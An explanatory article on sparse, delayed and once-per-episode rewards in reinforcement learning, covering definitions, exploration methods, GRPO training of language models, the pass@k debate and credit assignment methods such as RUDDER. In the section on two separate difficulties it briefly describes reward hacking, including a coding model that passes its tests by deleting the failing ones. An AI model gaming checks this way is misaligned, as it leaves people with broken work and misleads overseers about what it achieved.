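# Sparse and delayed rewards in reinforcement learning, and the difficulty of specifying reward for tasks judged only at completion

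## Reward, episodes and tasks judged at the end

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical scores, called rewards, without being shown the right action. A training algorithm adjusts the system so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. Engineers have used the method to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and, more recently, language models that write code.

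In standard reinforcement learning, a reward follows every action, but many useful tasks do not provide a reward at every step. A passenger can tell at the end of a taxi ride whether it was good, but would struggle to score each movement of the steering wheel. Rewards for such tasks tend to be sparse (almost always zero) or delayed (arriving long after the actions that earned them), and often both. The system may then learn slowly or not at all, because the reward contains so little information. Designers who add further rewards to help it learn may reward something they did not want.

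### States, policies, returns and values

The learner interacts with its surroundings, called the environment, in steps. At each step the environment is in some *state*, the learner picks an *action*, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, a single number. The learner picks actions using a rule called its *policy*, which is now usually a neural network. A policy can involve chance, for example by going left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3. One attempt at the task from start to finish is an *episode*, and the full record of its states and actions is its *trajectory*.

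Mathematicians call this arrangement a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the state must contain everything about the past that affects what happens next. A photograph of a ball in flight doesn't meet this condition because it doesn't show the ball's speed.

Training aims to raise the *return*, the sum of the rewards in an episode. Often later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, the return from step t onward is

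G(t) = R(t+1) + γ·R(t+2) + γ²·R(t+3) + …

where R(t+1) is the reward for the action at step t. Setting γ to 1 gives the plain sum. The *value* of a state under a policy is the return that the learner will collect on average if it starts in that state and follows that policy.

A robot starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid and can move up, down, left or right. A move into a wall leaves it where it is. Entering the top right corner earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other move earns 0. The shortest route takes four moves, so with γ = 0.9 its return is 0.9³, or about 0.73. A robot that arrives on its tenth move gets 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. Without discounting, both would get 1. For each square, the table gives the value for a robot that always takes a shortest route, then the value for a robot that picks among the four directions at random.

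| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.90 / 0.31 | 1.00 / 0.51 | goal |
| Middle | 0.81 / 0.25 | 0.90 / 0.34 | 1.00 / 0.51 |
| Bottom | 0.73 / 0.20 (start) | 0.81 / 0.25 | 0.90 / 0.31 |

The values rise toward the goal even though the reward is zero until the last move. A learner that knew them could choose each move well by stepping to the neighbouring square with the highest value. But it has to estimate the values from its own episodes, and if its estimates start at zero, they stay there until an episode reaches the goal. There are six shortest routes, and the random robot follows any given one with probability (1/4)⁴, so its chance of reaching the goal in the first four moves is 6/256, or about 2.3%.

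### Three tasks that people judge when they are over

Three tasks serve as examples from here on. The first is a drive across town. The state includes the car's sensor readings, and the actions are adjustments to steering, throttle and brake. At ten decisions a second, a twenty-minute trip involves 12,000 decisions. The second is an assembly task, in which a robot arm pushes a part into a socket until the part sits properly. The arm chooses small motions based on its joint positions and the forces it measures. The third is a software task, in which a language model has to fix a bug. Its actions include opening a file, editing a line and running a command, and the episode ends when it submits its change and a test suite runs.

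In all three, it is easier to judge the finished attempt than to score each action. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022) make this point about self-driving cars and robots in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*. Their example is a robot that folds a pile of clothes. It is unclear what reward each movement of the gripper should get, but anyone can see afterwards whether the clothes are folded.

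Tasks are judged only at the end partly because scoring every step is so much work. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, note that a person asked to score every moment of a drive might refuse, or might take too long to be useful. They add that people who have to rate every stage of a software interface may lose patience and give it lower scores as a result. Individual steps can also be hard to score. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, point out that someone judging a single driving action has to weigh safety, comfort and speed together. The value of a step also often depends on what happens later. Opening a particular file may be the key to fixing a bug or a waste of time, depending on what the model does with what it finds there.

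The argument is weaker for driving than for laundry. Folded clothes and repaired code can be inspected afterward, but a car parked at its destination shows no trace of a near miss ten minutes earlier. Du and colleagues suggest that stretches of a drive, such as passing through an intersection or parking, are easier to rate than single actions or whole trips. All three groups use these claims to motivate their mathematics and do not present them as findings about human raters.

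An *outcome reward* is a single score for a whole episode, given after it ends, while a *process reward* is a score for each step. *VeriGate* (2026) gives the same definitions for language models, where the outcome reward typically depends only on whether the final answer is correct. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models that act over many steps, the "workhorse" for these models is still an outcome reward, which the training algorithm spreads over the whole trajectory.

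### Sparse, delayed, once per episode, non-Markovian

Feedback on tasks like these can be poor in four ways that people often run together.

A reward is *sparse* when it is zero on almost all steps or almost all trajectories, so an untrained learner rarely receives any. Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025), in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, found that few studies define the term. They proposed measuring reward density, the share of possible transitions (a state, an action and the next state) that give more than the usual reward, which is typically zero. On the three-by-three grid, 32 transitions lead out of the eight ordinary squares and two of them give a reward above the usual level, so the density is 0.0625. They call a reward sparse when its density is above zero but far below one, and they set no threshold.

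The count is exact, but it can mislead about difficulty. Molinghen and Lenaerts built an environment with 101 transitions, three of them rewarded, and then deleted up to four of the unrewarded ones. Each deletion raised the reward density slightly, but a random explorer reached the exit less often. They chose the deletions to produce this effect, so it doesn't follow that density never matters. The example does show that how hard a task is for a learner depends on how often its current policy reaches a reward, which is why the definition above mentions trajectories as well as steps.

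A reward is *delayed* when it arrives many steps after the actions that caused it. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes two ways this happens. Sometimes an action leads to reward only if the right actions follow, as when a learner has to pick up a key now to open a door later. In other cases the early action has already decided the result, but the result appears only after a series of decisions that don't affect it.

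Delay and sparsity are separable. Consider a shower in which every turn of the tap changes the temperature twenty seconds later: there is feedback at every moment, all of it late. Now consider a keypad with 10,000 possible codes that pays at once for the right one. That reward is extremely sparse and has no delay at all. The survey, which complains that the literature often confounds the two, gives a formal measure of sparsity with no mention of time in it. An environment is ε-information-sparse if

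max over π of E[ D( P(Z | s, a) ‖ P(Z | s) ) ] ≤ ε

Here π is the policy, Z is the return, s is a state, a is an action, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The formula means that, under any policy, knowing which action the learner took hardly changes the forecast of its return.

There is some evidence that delay harms learning independently of sparsity. In a grid game where agents must block laser beams for one another, Molinghen and Lenaerts added a reward for each agent's first crossing of each beam and delayed it by zero to four steps. Rewards were equally dense in every version, but agents learned better policies the sooner the reward came.

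In *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, Vastola and Rajan (2026) analysed a mathematical model of a learner that must finish an episode close to a target. Learning time grew exponentially with the number of spatial dimensions but did not depend on the number of time steps. However, their equations average out the randomness in each training update, and that randomness is one of the main reasons long delays hurt real learners. The model is therefore good evidence that sparsity and delay are different problems, but weaker evidence that delay is the less serious one.

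Feedback comes *once per episode* when the learner receives a single number at the end. Each action may still have its own underlying reward. Efroni and colleagues assume this is true of every action in a drive, but that the learner sees only the total. The individual rewards cannot be worked out from one total. Du and colleagues divide an episode of H steps into m equal segments and give feedback at the end of each. Setting m = H gives standard reinforcement learning, and m = 1 gives feedback once per episode.

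Feedback given only at the end of an episode is zero on every step but the last, so it is sparse across steps, though it need not be sparse across episodes. A pass/fail mark from a strict driving examiner gives a beginner almost no information, because every attempt fails. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) replaces pass or fail with a grade on a scale of several levels, which can distinguish a bad drive from a terrible one.

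A reward is *Markovian* if it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, and *non-Markovian* if it also depends on earlier history. A win at chess is delayed, often by dozens of moves, but its reward is Markovian because the final position is enough to identify checkmate. A violation of the rule "never brake hard twice" can be detected immediately, but a penalty for it is non-Markovian because the second hard stop looks just like the first without the history. Adding a record of whether the car has already braked hard to the state makes the penalty Markovian. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) uses small automata to keep such records. It includes an example of a reward that is both delayed and history-dependent, in which a miner who reaches the market earns 1 for having collected gold earlier and 1.1 for having collected platinum.

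A pass/fail verdict can also make the best action depend on what happened earlier in the episode, even when the underlying score is a plain sum over steps. Chatterji and colleagues, who prove that learning from one pass/fail mark per episode is possible, assume that each trajectory has a hidden score z and passes with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), an S-shaped curve. Under this assumption, a driver with one decision left might choose between a safe action that adds 1 to the score and a gamble that adds 3 or subtracts 1 with equal chance, so that both add 1 on average. If the score so far is −3, the safe action passes 12% of the time and the gamble 26%. If it is +3, the safe action passes 98% of the time and the gamble 94%. Du and colleagues avoid this dependence by keeping the sum as the goal and treating the pass/fail mark only as evidence about it.

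| Reward | Sparse | Delayed | Once per episode | Non-Markovian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win at chess | by steps | yes | yes | no |
| Shower temperature, twenty seconds late | no | yes | no | no, if the state includes the water in the pipe |
| Keypad that pays at once for the right code | yes | no | no | no |
| Penalty at the second hard stop | depends on the driver | no | no | yes |
| Total of hidden per-second comfort scores | by steps | yes | yes | no |

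### How papers use the words

The terms "sparse" and "delayed" have no standard usage. Holmes and Chi (2025), in *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards*, define them as mutually exclusive: a delayed reward comes only at the end of an episode, a sparse one is "not immediate, but also not delayed", and a dense one is immediate. By these definitions, the reward for winning a chess game is delayed, not sparse. Hafner (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning From Raw Pixels in Doom*, a thesis on a shooting game, treats "sparse and delayed" as a single problem of rare feedback. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts a reward of −1 on every step as sparse. This is reasonable in that a constant penalty doesn't indicate progress, but the reward is never zero.

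Vastola and Rajan use "spatial sparsity" where few actions earn a high reward and "temporal sparsity" where reward comes only after a sequence of actions. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) extends the term to rewards that an automaton can reproduce without tracking the history needed to solve the task. Such a reward doesn't show the learner what it has to remember. The paper uses this broader definition because the number of rewards could not explain its results. The same exploration bonus affected how neural-network designs compared differently across three test tasks, even though rewards were equally rare in all three.

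From here on, the four words have the meanings given above, and a reward can have several of these properties at once. What Vastola and Rajan call "temporal sparsity" counts as a form of delay, and a reward is not considered sparse merely because the task requires memory.

### Two separate difficulties

All four properties make a signal hard to learn from, which is a separate problem from whether it captures what its designers intend. A reward of 1 for winning at chess specifies the goal exactly, but a beginner who plays at random against a strong opponent will learn almost nothing from it. A reward for every metre the car moves forward is easy to learn from, but maximising it leads to terrible driving. This second reward is a *misspecified objective*, meaning that it ranks some behaviours differently from how the people it is meant to serve would rank them. A system is *reward hacking* when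 it scores well on the reward as written but fails at what the designers wanted. *Reward engineering* is the work of designing a reward, or a procedure for producing one, so that a system that maximises it behaves as intended.

In practice, reducing one of these two difficulties tends to worsen the other. Hafner observes that designers settle for rare feedback when a more informative reward is hard to write, or when they do not want to bias the solutions the learner might find. Adding rewards for intermediate steps makes learning easier but gives designers more ways to make mistakes. *VeriGate* describes the same trade-off for language models. An outcome reward is hard to cheat if the checker is trustworthy, but it does not show which steps helped, while learned models that score individual steps can be biased and open to hacking.

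Giving a reward at the end doesn't guarantee that it is correct, either. In the software task, rewarding the model only when all tests pass can fail in two ways. A weak model almost never earns the reward, so it has little to learn from. A capable model with permission to edit the tests can earn it by deleting any that fail.

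## Sparse reward: reaching a first success

A model that never passes the tests gets the same score for every attempt, so its scores contain no information about which actions to repeat. The training formula shows this directly. *Policy-gradient* methods, the family of algorithms that trains most language models with rewards, change the network's parameters in proportion to

average over attempts of (R − b) · ∇ log π(τ)

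Here R is the return of one attempt, b is a baseline (usually the average return), and ∇ log π(τ) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the trajectory τ more likely. The update makes attempts with returns above the baseline more likely and those below it less likely. If every attempt returns 0, the baseline is also 0 and the parameters don't change.

Methods that estimate values get stuck in the same way. For example, the estimates of the robot on the three-by-three grid stay at zero until it reaches the goal. *An Overview of Environmental Features that Impact Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Catacora Ocana, Capobianco and Nardi, 2023) describes the learner as trying to climb a flat surface. The usual ways of adding randomness, such as sometimes taking a random action, don't help much, because without any reward they amount to choosing evenly among all actions.

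### How rare a first success can be

Suppose a task offers four actions at each step, and exactly one sequence of 20 actions earns the reward. A random policy finds it with probability (1/4)²⁰, or about once in 1.1 trillion episodes. At a thousand episodes a second, the first success takes about 35 years on average.

A competent policy does much better, but its success rate still falls as episodes get longer. If it picks the right action 95% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes 36% (0.95²⁰) of 20-step episodes and 0.6% of 100-step episodes. Real tasks are usually easier, because many action sequences work and a policy can recover from some mistakes, as a driver who drifts can steer back.

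The same problem appears in the training of language models. A popular algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), known for its use in the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The model attempts each problem several times, and attempt i gets the score

A(i) = (r(i) − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If all the attempts fail, every numerator is zero and the problem contributes nothing. The same is true if they all succeed. With a 1% success rate and groups of eight attempts, every attempt fails in 0.99⁸, or 92%, of groups. At a 50% success rate, the attempts all fail or all succeed in fewer than 1% of groups.

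*RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026) trained a model with about a billion parameters on short programming problems, using a group of four attempts per problem. 83% of attempts earned no reward, and 74% of groups gave no signal. If every problem had been equally hard, only about 47% of groups would have contained no success (0.83⁴), so the successes must have been concentrated on the easier problems. *POPE* (2026) describes the resulting feedback loop, in which the model keeps improving on problems it can already solve and stops learning on hard ones. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a strong negative correlation (r = −0.86) between the share of problems with no correct attempt and the model's relative performance. This doesn't show that the groups with no correct attempt caused the poor performance, because a weaker model also fails more often.

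Groups in which every attempt fails can still change the model in two ways. First, many training set-ups penalize the model for drifting from its original version, and *VeriGate* points out that this penalty still acts when the rewards are all equal. It can then undo earlier learning on hard problems. Second, designers can score each failure −1 without subtracting the group average, as *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) does. Every wrong attempt then becomes less likely. This helps when the model is choosing among a few plausible approaches, but not when it rules out only eight of a trillion possible sequences.

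### Exploration bonuses and Montezuma's Revenge

One remedy is to give the learner a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. A simple bonus is α/√N, where N is the number of times the learner has visited the state and α sets the bonus's size. The bonus is α on the first visit and α/10 on the hundredth. This approach assumes that unfamiliar states tend to lie on the way to the reward, and that the designer has a sensible way to decide when two states count as the same. If every small change in a camera image counts as a new state, a robot can collect bonuses by watching leaves move.

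The standard test of such methods was *Montezuma's Revenge*, a 1980s Atari game. Torrey (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning via Reasoning from Demonstration*, notes that leaving the first room takes several hundred well-chosen actions, and that the room's only rewards are 100 points for a key and 300 for getting out. To reach the key, the player has to use ladders, jump to a pole and a platform, and avoid an enemy. DQN, the program that first mastered many Atari games, still scored 0 after 200 million frames, according to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Exploration bonuses eventually raised scores to about 11,000. Catacora Ocana and colleagues caution that one method that reached this level does badly in worlds with irrelevant moving objects, or where the learner has to retrace its steps.

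*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) attributes the failures of earlier exploration methods to two faults. A learner could lose track of a promising area after exploring elsewhere, and the random actions it took on the way back could stop it from getting there. The paper's method, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of the states it has reached and groups similar-looking ones into "cells". It repeatedly picks a promising cell, returns there by restoring a saved state of the simulator, and takes about a hundred random actions. It adds new cells to the archive and replaces the old route to a known cell when it finds a better one. A second phase then uses the good trajectories from this search as demonstrations to train a policy that works even when the game includes some randomness.

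| Player | Score on *Montezuma's Revenge* |
|---|---|
| DQN | 0 |
| Average human | 4,753 |
| Best earlier algorithm | 11,618 |
| Go-Explore | 43,791 |
| Go-Explore with knowledge of the game, without restoring saved states | 97,728 |
| Go-Explore with knowledge of the game | 1,731,645 |
| Human world record | 1.2 million |

"Knowledge of the game" here means that the cells recorded the room, position, level and keys held instead of a downscaled image of the screen. The large gap between the scores shows how much performance depends on which states are treated as the same. The main version also assumes that the designer can save and restore the environment, which is easy in a simulator but impossible for a car on a real road. The version without restored states trains a policy to return to a chosen cell, which takes extra steps.

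Ecoffet and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a particular shelf, with a reward only at the end. PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, obtained no reward in a billion frames. A method with exploration bonuses also obtained none, although it used 50 times as many frames as Go-Explore's search. Go-Explore found successful trajectories for all four shelves, and the policies trained from these trajectories succeeded in 99% of trials.

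### Treating a failure as success at something else

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) builds a training method on the observation that a missed shot at a hockey goal would have scored if the net had stood further to the right. The paper's example is a row of n switches. The learner flips one switch per step and gets a reward of −1 until the row matches a target pattern. With 40 switches there are about 1.1 trillion patterns, so a random learner almost never gets any reward except −1. Exploration bonuses don't help, because there are far too many new patterns to visit.

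Hindsight replay works as follows:

1. The learner attempts the task with a goal, such as a target pattern, as one of the inputs to its policy.
2. The algorithm stores the attempt in memory with its original goal and rewards.
3. It stores a second copy in which the goal is the pattern the learner actually ended on, and recalculates the rewards. The last step now counts as a success.
4. It trains the policy on both copies.

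Because the network takes the goal as an input, what it learns about reaching one pattern can carry over to others. DQN alone solved the puzzle with up to 13 switches, and adding hindsight replay raised this to 50.

The method needs a family of related goals, a way to tell which goal a given state satisfies, and an *off-policy* algorithm, meaning one that can learn from data its current policy would not have produced. These conditions suit tasks that involve moving objects. In simulation, a robot arm learned to push a box, slide a puck and lift a box to a target almost perfectly, while the same algorithm without hindsight failed at all three. The lifting task was made easier by starting half of the training episodes with the box already in the gripper. On a physical robot, the lifting policy worked in two of five trials, then in all five after the team retrained it with noise in its position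 readings.

In the assembly task, an attempt that leaves the part two millimetres from the socket shows how to move a part to that spot, but it shows less about how to seat the part. Relabelling suits the software task even less, because a patch that fails its tests is rarely the correct fix for some other identifiable bug. Relabelling can also make lucky outcomes look more reliable than they were, as when a puck bounces into a corner by chance and the corner is relabelled as the goal.

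### Demonstrations and easier starts

If a person can do the task, a recorded demonstration can help the learner reach its first success. Torrey surveys several ways to use one. A designer can train the policy to imitate the demonstration and then continue with reinforcement learning, let an imitation of the demonstrator choose some of the early actions, or mix the recorded steps into the training data. All of these methods rely on the demonstrator's situation resembling the learner's. In robotics, people can also correct the machine during training, as in later work on assembly.

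Demonstrations also provide states from which a learner can start. In the task with one correct sequence of 20 actions, a learner that starts one step from the goal succeeds a quarter of the time. Once it has mastered that step, it can start two steps away, where it again has to guess only one action. At about four attempts for each of the 20 steps, it needs about 80 attempts to find every correct action, plus any practice needed to make each one reliable. The number of attempts needed for the search therefore grows linearly with the length of the task instead of exponentially.

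This method, called a *reverse curriculum*, requires someone to know a goal state and be able to start episodes near it. Catacora Ocana and colleagues describe a version that needs no complete demonstration. It begins with a few states around the goal and adds the new states that the learner reaches from them. Backing away from the goal this way only works if actions are reversible, so it suits fitting a part into a socket, which a robot can pull back out, but not gluing a joint, which it can't undo.

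Restarting a language model partway through a task often requires only supplying the earlier text. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) gives the model the opening of a solution to a hard mathematics problem and then withdraws it. *Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts models near the end of successful runs and moves the start backward. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, its 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 90.1% success, compared with 72.8% for ordinary GRPO. On an online shopping task, the figures were 80.2% and 56.8%. These gains can't be attributed entirely to the curriculum, because the method also changes how training divides the reward among actions, and the GRPO figures come from earlier work.

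### Which remedies change the objective

Exploration bonuses change the reward. While a bonus lasts, the learner maximises the task reward plus novelty, so it may take a long detour instead of finishing quickly. A bonus of α/√N shrinks as the visit count N grows, and the distortion shrinks with it, but a bonus that doesn't fade can permanently bias the learner towards novelty. Rewarding a learner for resembling a demonstrator also changes the reward, and can keep the learner from surpassing the demonstrator.

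Go-Explore uses novelty to choose where to search next and trains the final policy on the game's score. Hindsight replay keeps the rule for judging success and applies it to other goals. Reverse curricula change only the starting point, provided training ends with episodes from the real start. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that hints also leave the reward unchanged while making informative attempts more common. These methods can still affect which of several equally rewarded solutions the learner settles on, because it tends to keep the first one it finds.

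Leaving the objective unchanged also preserves its faults. Go-Explore's search found some successful robot trajectories that placed the object gently on the shelf and others that threw it there, and both kinds received the same reward.

### Pretraining supplies the first successes

Large language models have a much better starting point than an Atari player acting at random. They have already learned to predict large amounts of text, so they sometimes write correct solutions to many problems. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested how much this matters by rewarding models only for producing a particular 14-word film quotation. Drawing 14 words at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would produce it about once in 10⁶⁶ attempts. One seven-billion-parameter model produced it about 3.5% of the time before this training.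 The model made no progress for 40 training steps, then learned to produce the quotation reliably. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned to do so.

Those two models differ in more than their starting rates, so the numbers don't establish a threshold. Changing the starting rate of a single model gives a cleaner comparison. When Clay and colleagues first trained models to produce the quotation some of the time, reinforcement learning quickly taught them to produce it reliably, but it failed completely when the quotation had first been trained out. They also tried a graded reward based on edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions separating the output from the target. When this reward was informative enough, models could learn behaviour they had almost never produced before.

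Pretraining therefore makes many otherwise impossible searches feasible, but on the hardest problems the success rate is still close to zero.

### Does outcome training teach new abilities?

If training can reinforce only what a model already does occasionally, it may be making old abilities more reliable without adding any. Researchers have argued about this since 2025, mostly using a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a problem with success rate p,

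pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). Training that raises its success rate to 60% raises pass@1 by 59 percentage points, but pass@256 by only about 8. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) therefore counts a model as having gained a new ability if it can now solve problems that it couldn't solve before with the same large number of attempts.

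Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied this test to models trained on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems when k was small, but the original models overtook them as k grew. On one mathematics benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The team read the reasoning behind correct answers to 25 grade-school problems that the original model rarely solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

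Several later results support the same conclusion. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a model got right only after training, and found that the original model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. These were also grade-school problems, which a model is likely to have some hidden ability to solve before training. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed which outputs the model chose but not how it represented arithmetic errors internally.

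Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, located the change more precisely. They let an untrained model write solutions to competition problems, but substituted the trained model's preferred token (a word or piece of a word) wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was about 4% of tokens. Accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Making the untrained model favour its own most likely solutions gave no such gain. The untrained model could therefore write nearly all of a solution, but training had changed which token was chosen at a few decisive points.

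The best evidence that training can produce new abilities comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). The team wrote programming puzzles in an invented language, so that no model could have seen solutions during pretraining. On one family of 100 test puzzles, the original model solved none with 128 attempts at each. Training with GRPO on a pass/fail reward made no progress. The team then rewarded the fraction of tests passed for about 100 steps, which produced almost no complete solutions, and switched back to pass/fail. The model solved under 1% of puzzles for another 450 steps, and then its success rate suddenly rose to nearly 100%. In a separate set of tasks, simulating bouncing balls, trained models handled harder and recombined versions but still did badly when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

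Chen and colleagues found that ordinary training enabled the model to solve some problems that the original model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Overall pass@256 therefore fell despite the gains. When the team trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts and gave each failure a reward of −1, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. However, a model with a 0.1% success rate has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so the original model may already have been able to solve some of the newly solved problems, but only rarely.

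Models have had mixed results in combining skills they already have. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on mathematical skills separately and found that they usually failed on problems that required two of them together. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models directly on two-part problems. A four-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 69% accuracy on three-part problems, compared with 40% after training on ordinary problems. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that a model taught two strategies before reinforcement learning could learn when to use each, while a model taught only one made essentially no progress on problems suited to the other.

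The disagreement is partly about the word "new". A language model gives some probability to every possible text, and Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would solve any problem given astronomically many attempts. Strictly speaking, raising a success rate from one in a million to one in two only makes the model more reliable, but anyone using it would call the result a new ability. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, attributes many of the apparent conflicts to differences in how well the original model suited the task.

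The experiments agree more on what a pass/fail reward does than on what to call it. It mostly makes a model more reliable at what it can already sometimes do. The clearest improvement beyond that, reported by Sun and colleagues, required a temporary reward for partial progress. The models in these studies were small by current standards, mostly between one and 32 billion parameters. A larger model occasionally solves harder problems before this training starts, so the same pass/fail reward can make it more reliable on those problems too.

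## Delayed reward: working out which actions earned the result

A model that sometimes fixes the bug has a reward to learn from, but one score for the whole attempt doesn't show which actions mattered. A successful attempt might contain forty commands, of which three found and repaired the fault, thirty made no difference and seven made the code worse. *Credit assignment* means working out how much each action contributed to a later result.

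Marvin Minsky named the credit assignment problem in a 1961 article, *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*. A program makes a huge number of decisions in winning a game of chess, and Minsky asked how to divide the credit for the win among them. Richard Sutton's 1984 doctoral thesis, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished this from the problem of finding which internal parts of the learner produced an action. In a neural network, backpropagation is the standard way to solve the second problem, by calculating how each parameter affected the output. It doesn't identify which of many actions, taken at different times, led to the result.

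### Waiting for the result or passing estimates back

The simplest approach, *Monte Carlo* learning, waits until the episode ends and credits every action with the return that followed it. A useless command gets full credit if the attempt happens to succeed. Over many attempts these errors cancel out, because the useless command appears in failures as often as in successes. The estimates are therefore unbiased, meaning right on average, but each one is noisy.

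*Temporal-difference* (TD) learning doesn't wait for the end. After each step, it moves its estimate of the current state's value towards the reward just received plus its estimate for the next state:

V(s) ← V(s) + α · [R + γ·V(s′) − V(s)]

Here s′ is the next state and α, the learning rate, sets the size of the adjustment. Chance events later in the episode no longer affect the update directly, because V(s′) averages over earlier episodes. This makes TD learning less noisy, but it is biased while V(s′) is wrong.

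Suppose the robot on the three-by-three grid follows the same four-move route in every episode, with all estimates starting at zero, α = 0.1 and no discounting. After the first success, Monte Carlo learning raises the estimates for all four squares on the route to 0.1, while TD learning raises only the estimate for the square next to the goal. With TD learning, each further success raises the estimate for one more square back along the route, so the starting square's estimate stays at zero until the fourth success, when it reaches 0.0001. That estimate passes half its true value after 37 successes, compared with seven for Monte Carlo learning.

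On a fixed route like this one, the number of successes TD learning needs grows roughly in proportion to the delay. In worse cases, the number of updates needed to correct the bias can grow exponentially with the number of steps between action and reward, as Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues prove in *RUDDER* (2019). Delay also makes Monte Carlo learning harder, because it has to average over all the ways an episode could continue.

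Many practical algorithms combine the two approaches. PPO usually trains a second network, called a *critic*, to estimate V, and calculates each action's *advantage*, which is how much better the action was than the policy's average choice in that state:

δ(t) = R(t+1) + γ·V(s(t+1)) − V(s(t))

A(t) = δ(t) + γλ·δ(t+1) + (γλ)²·δ(t+2) + …

With λ = 0, the advantage depends on one step's reward and the critic's estimate for the next state, as in TD learning. With λ = 1, the critic's later estimates cancel out, leaving the actual return minus V(s(t)). Designers choose a λ between 0 and 1 based on how much they trust the critic.

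### How much noise a single total adds

Suppose an episode has 100 steps, and the reward at each step varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. To find out whether action A at step 30 earns more than action B, a learner tries each action in n episodes and compares the averages. The true difference is 0.5.

If the learner observes the reward for step 30 itself, the standard error of the difference is √(2/n). If it observes only the total, the variances of all 100 steps add up and the standard error is √(200/n). Reducing the standard error to 0.125, a quarter of the effect, takes 128 episodes with each action using the step's own reward and 12,800 using the total. The total requires 100 times as many episodes because it includes the variance of 100 steps instead of one.

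This calculation assumes that the action affects only the reward for its own step. If the action also changes what happens later, the reward for step 30 is still precise but leaves out those later effects, which the total includes. The calculation also assumes that the noise in each step is independent. If one cause affects every step, such as heavy rain throughout a drive, the total is even noisier.

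Pass/fail scores also make it hard to detect the effect of a single decision. If an early decision raises the chance of fixing a bug from 50% to 52%, it takes about 5,000 attempts with that decision and 5,000 without it before the difference is twice its standard error. Training doesn't have to measure every decision separately, though, because evidence from many tasks adds up. A network that learns to read the error message first on one bug can do the same on others.

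### RUDDER: moving the reward to where the prediction changes

RUDDER, short for "return decomposition for delayed rewards", replaces one late reward with earlier rewards that add up to the same total. It trains a network on completed episodes to predict the final return at every step from everything that has happened so far. Each step then receives the change in the prediction as its reward. If finding the faulty line of code raises the predicted return from 0.2 to 0.7, that step gets 0.5. A correction at the end of the episode makes up any difference between the final prediction and the actual return.

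Here is how this would work for one successful attempt at the software task, with invented predictions:

| Step | Predicted return afterwards | Reward for the step |
|---|---|---|
| List the files | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Read an unrelated file | 0.2 | 0 |
| Find the faulty line | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Repair it | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Make a needless edit elsewhere | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| Correction when the tests pass | actual return: 1 | 0.2 |

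The rewards add up to 1, the same as the original reward. To leave the best policies unchanged, the redistributed rewards in every episode must sum to the original return. Every policy then keeps the same average return, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove this for episodes of limited length without discounting. It holds even if the predictions are poor, provided the correction is included. Without the correction, the learner would maximise the predicted return instead of the actual one.

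Good predictions matter for speed. In the ideal case, the average reward for each step equals the difference between two consecutive action values:

average R(t+1) = q(s(t), a(t)) − q(s(t−1), a(t−1))

where q(s, a) is the average return, under the original reward, after taking action a in state s. The expected sum of all later rewards is then zero at every step. To compare two actions in the same state, the learner can average the rewards they receive immediately and ignore everything afterwards, which removes most of the noise in the 100-step example. The redistributed reward depends on the previous state and action as well as the current ones, so it is usually non-Markovian.

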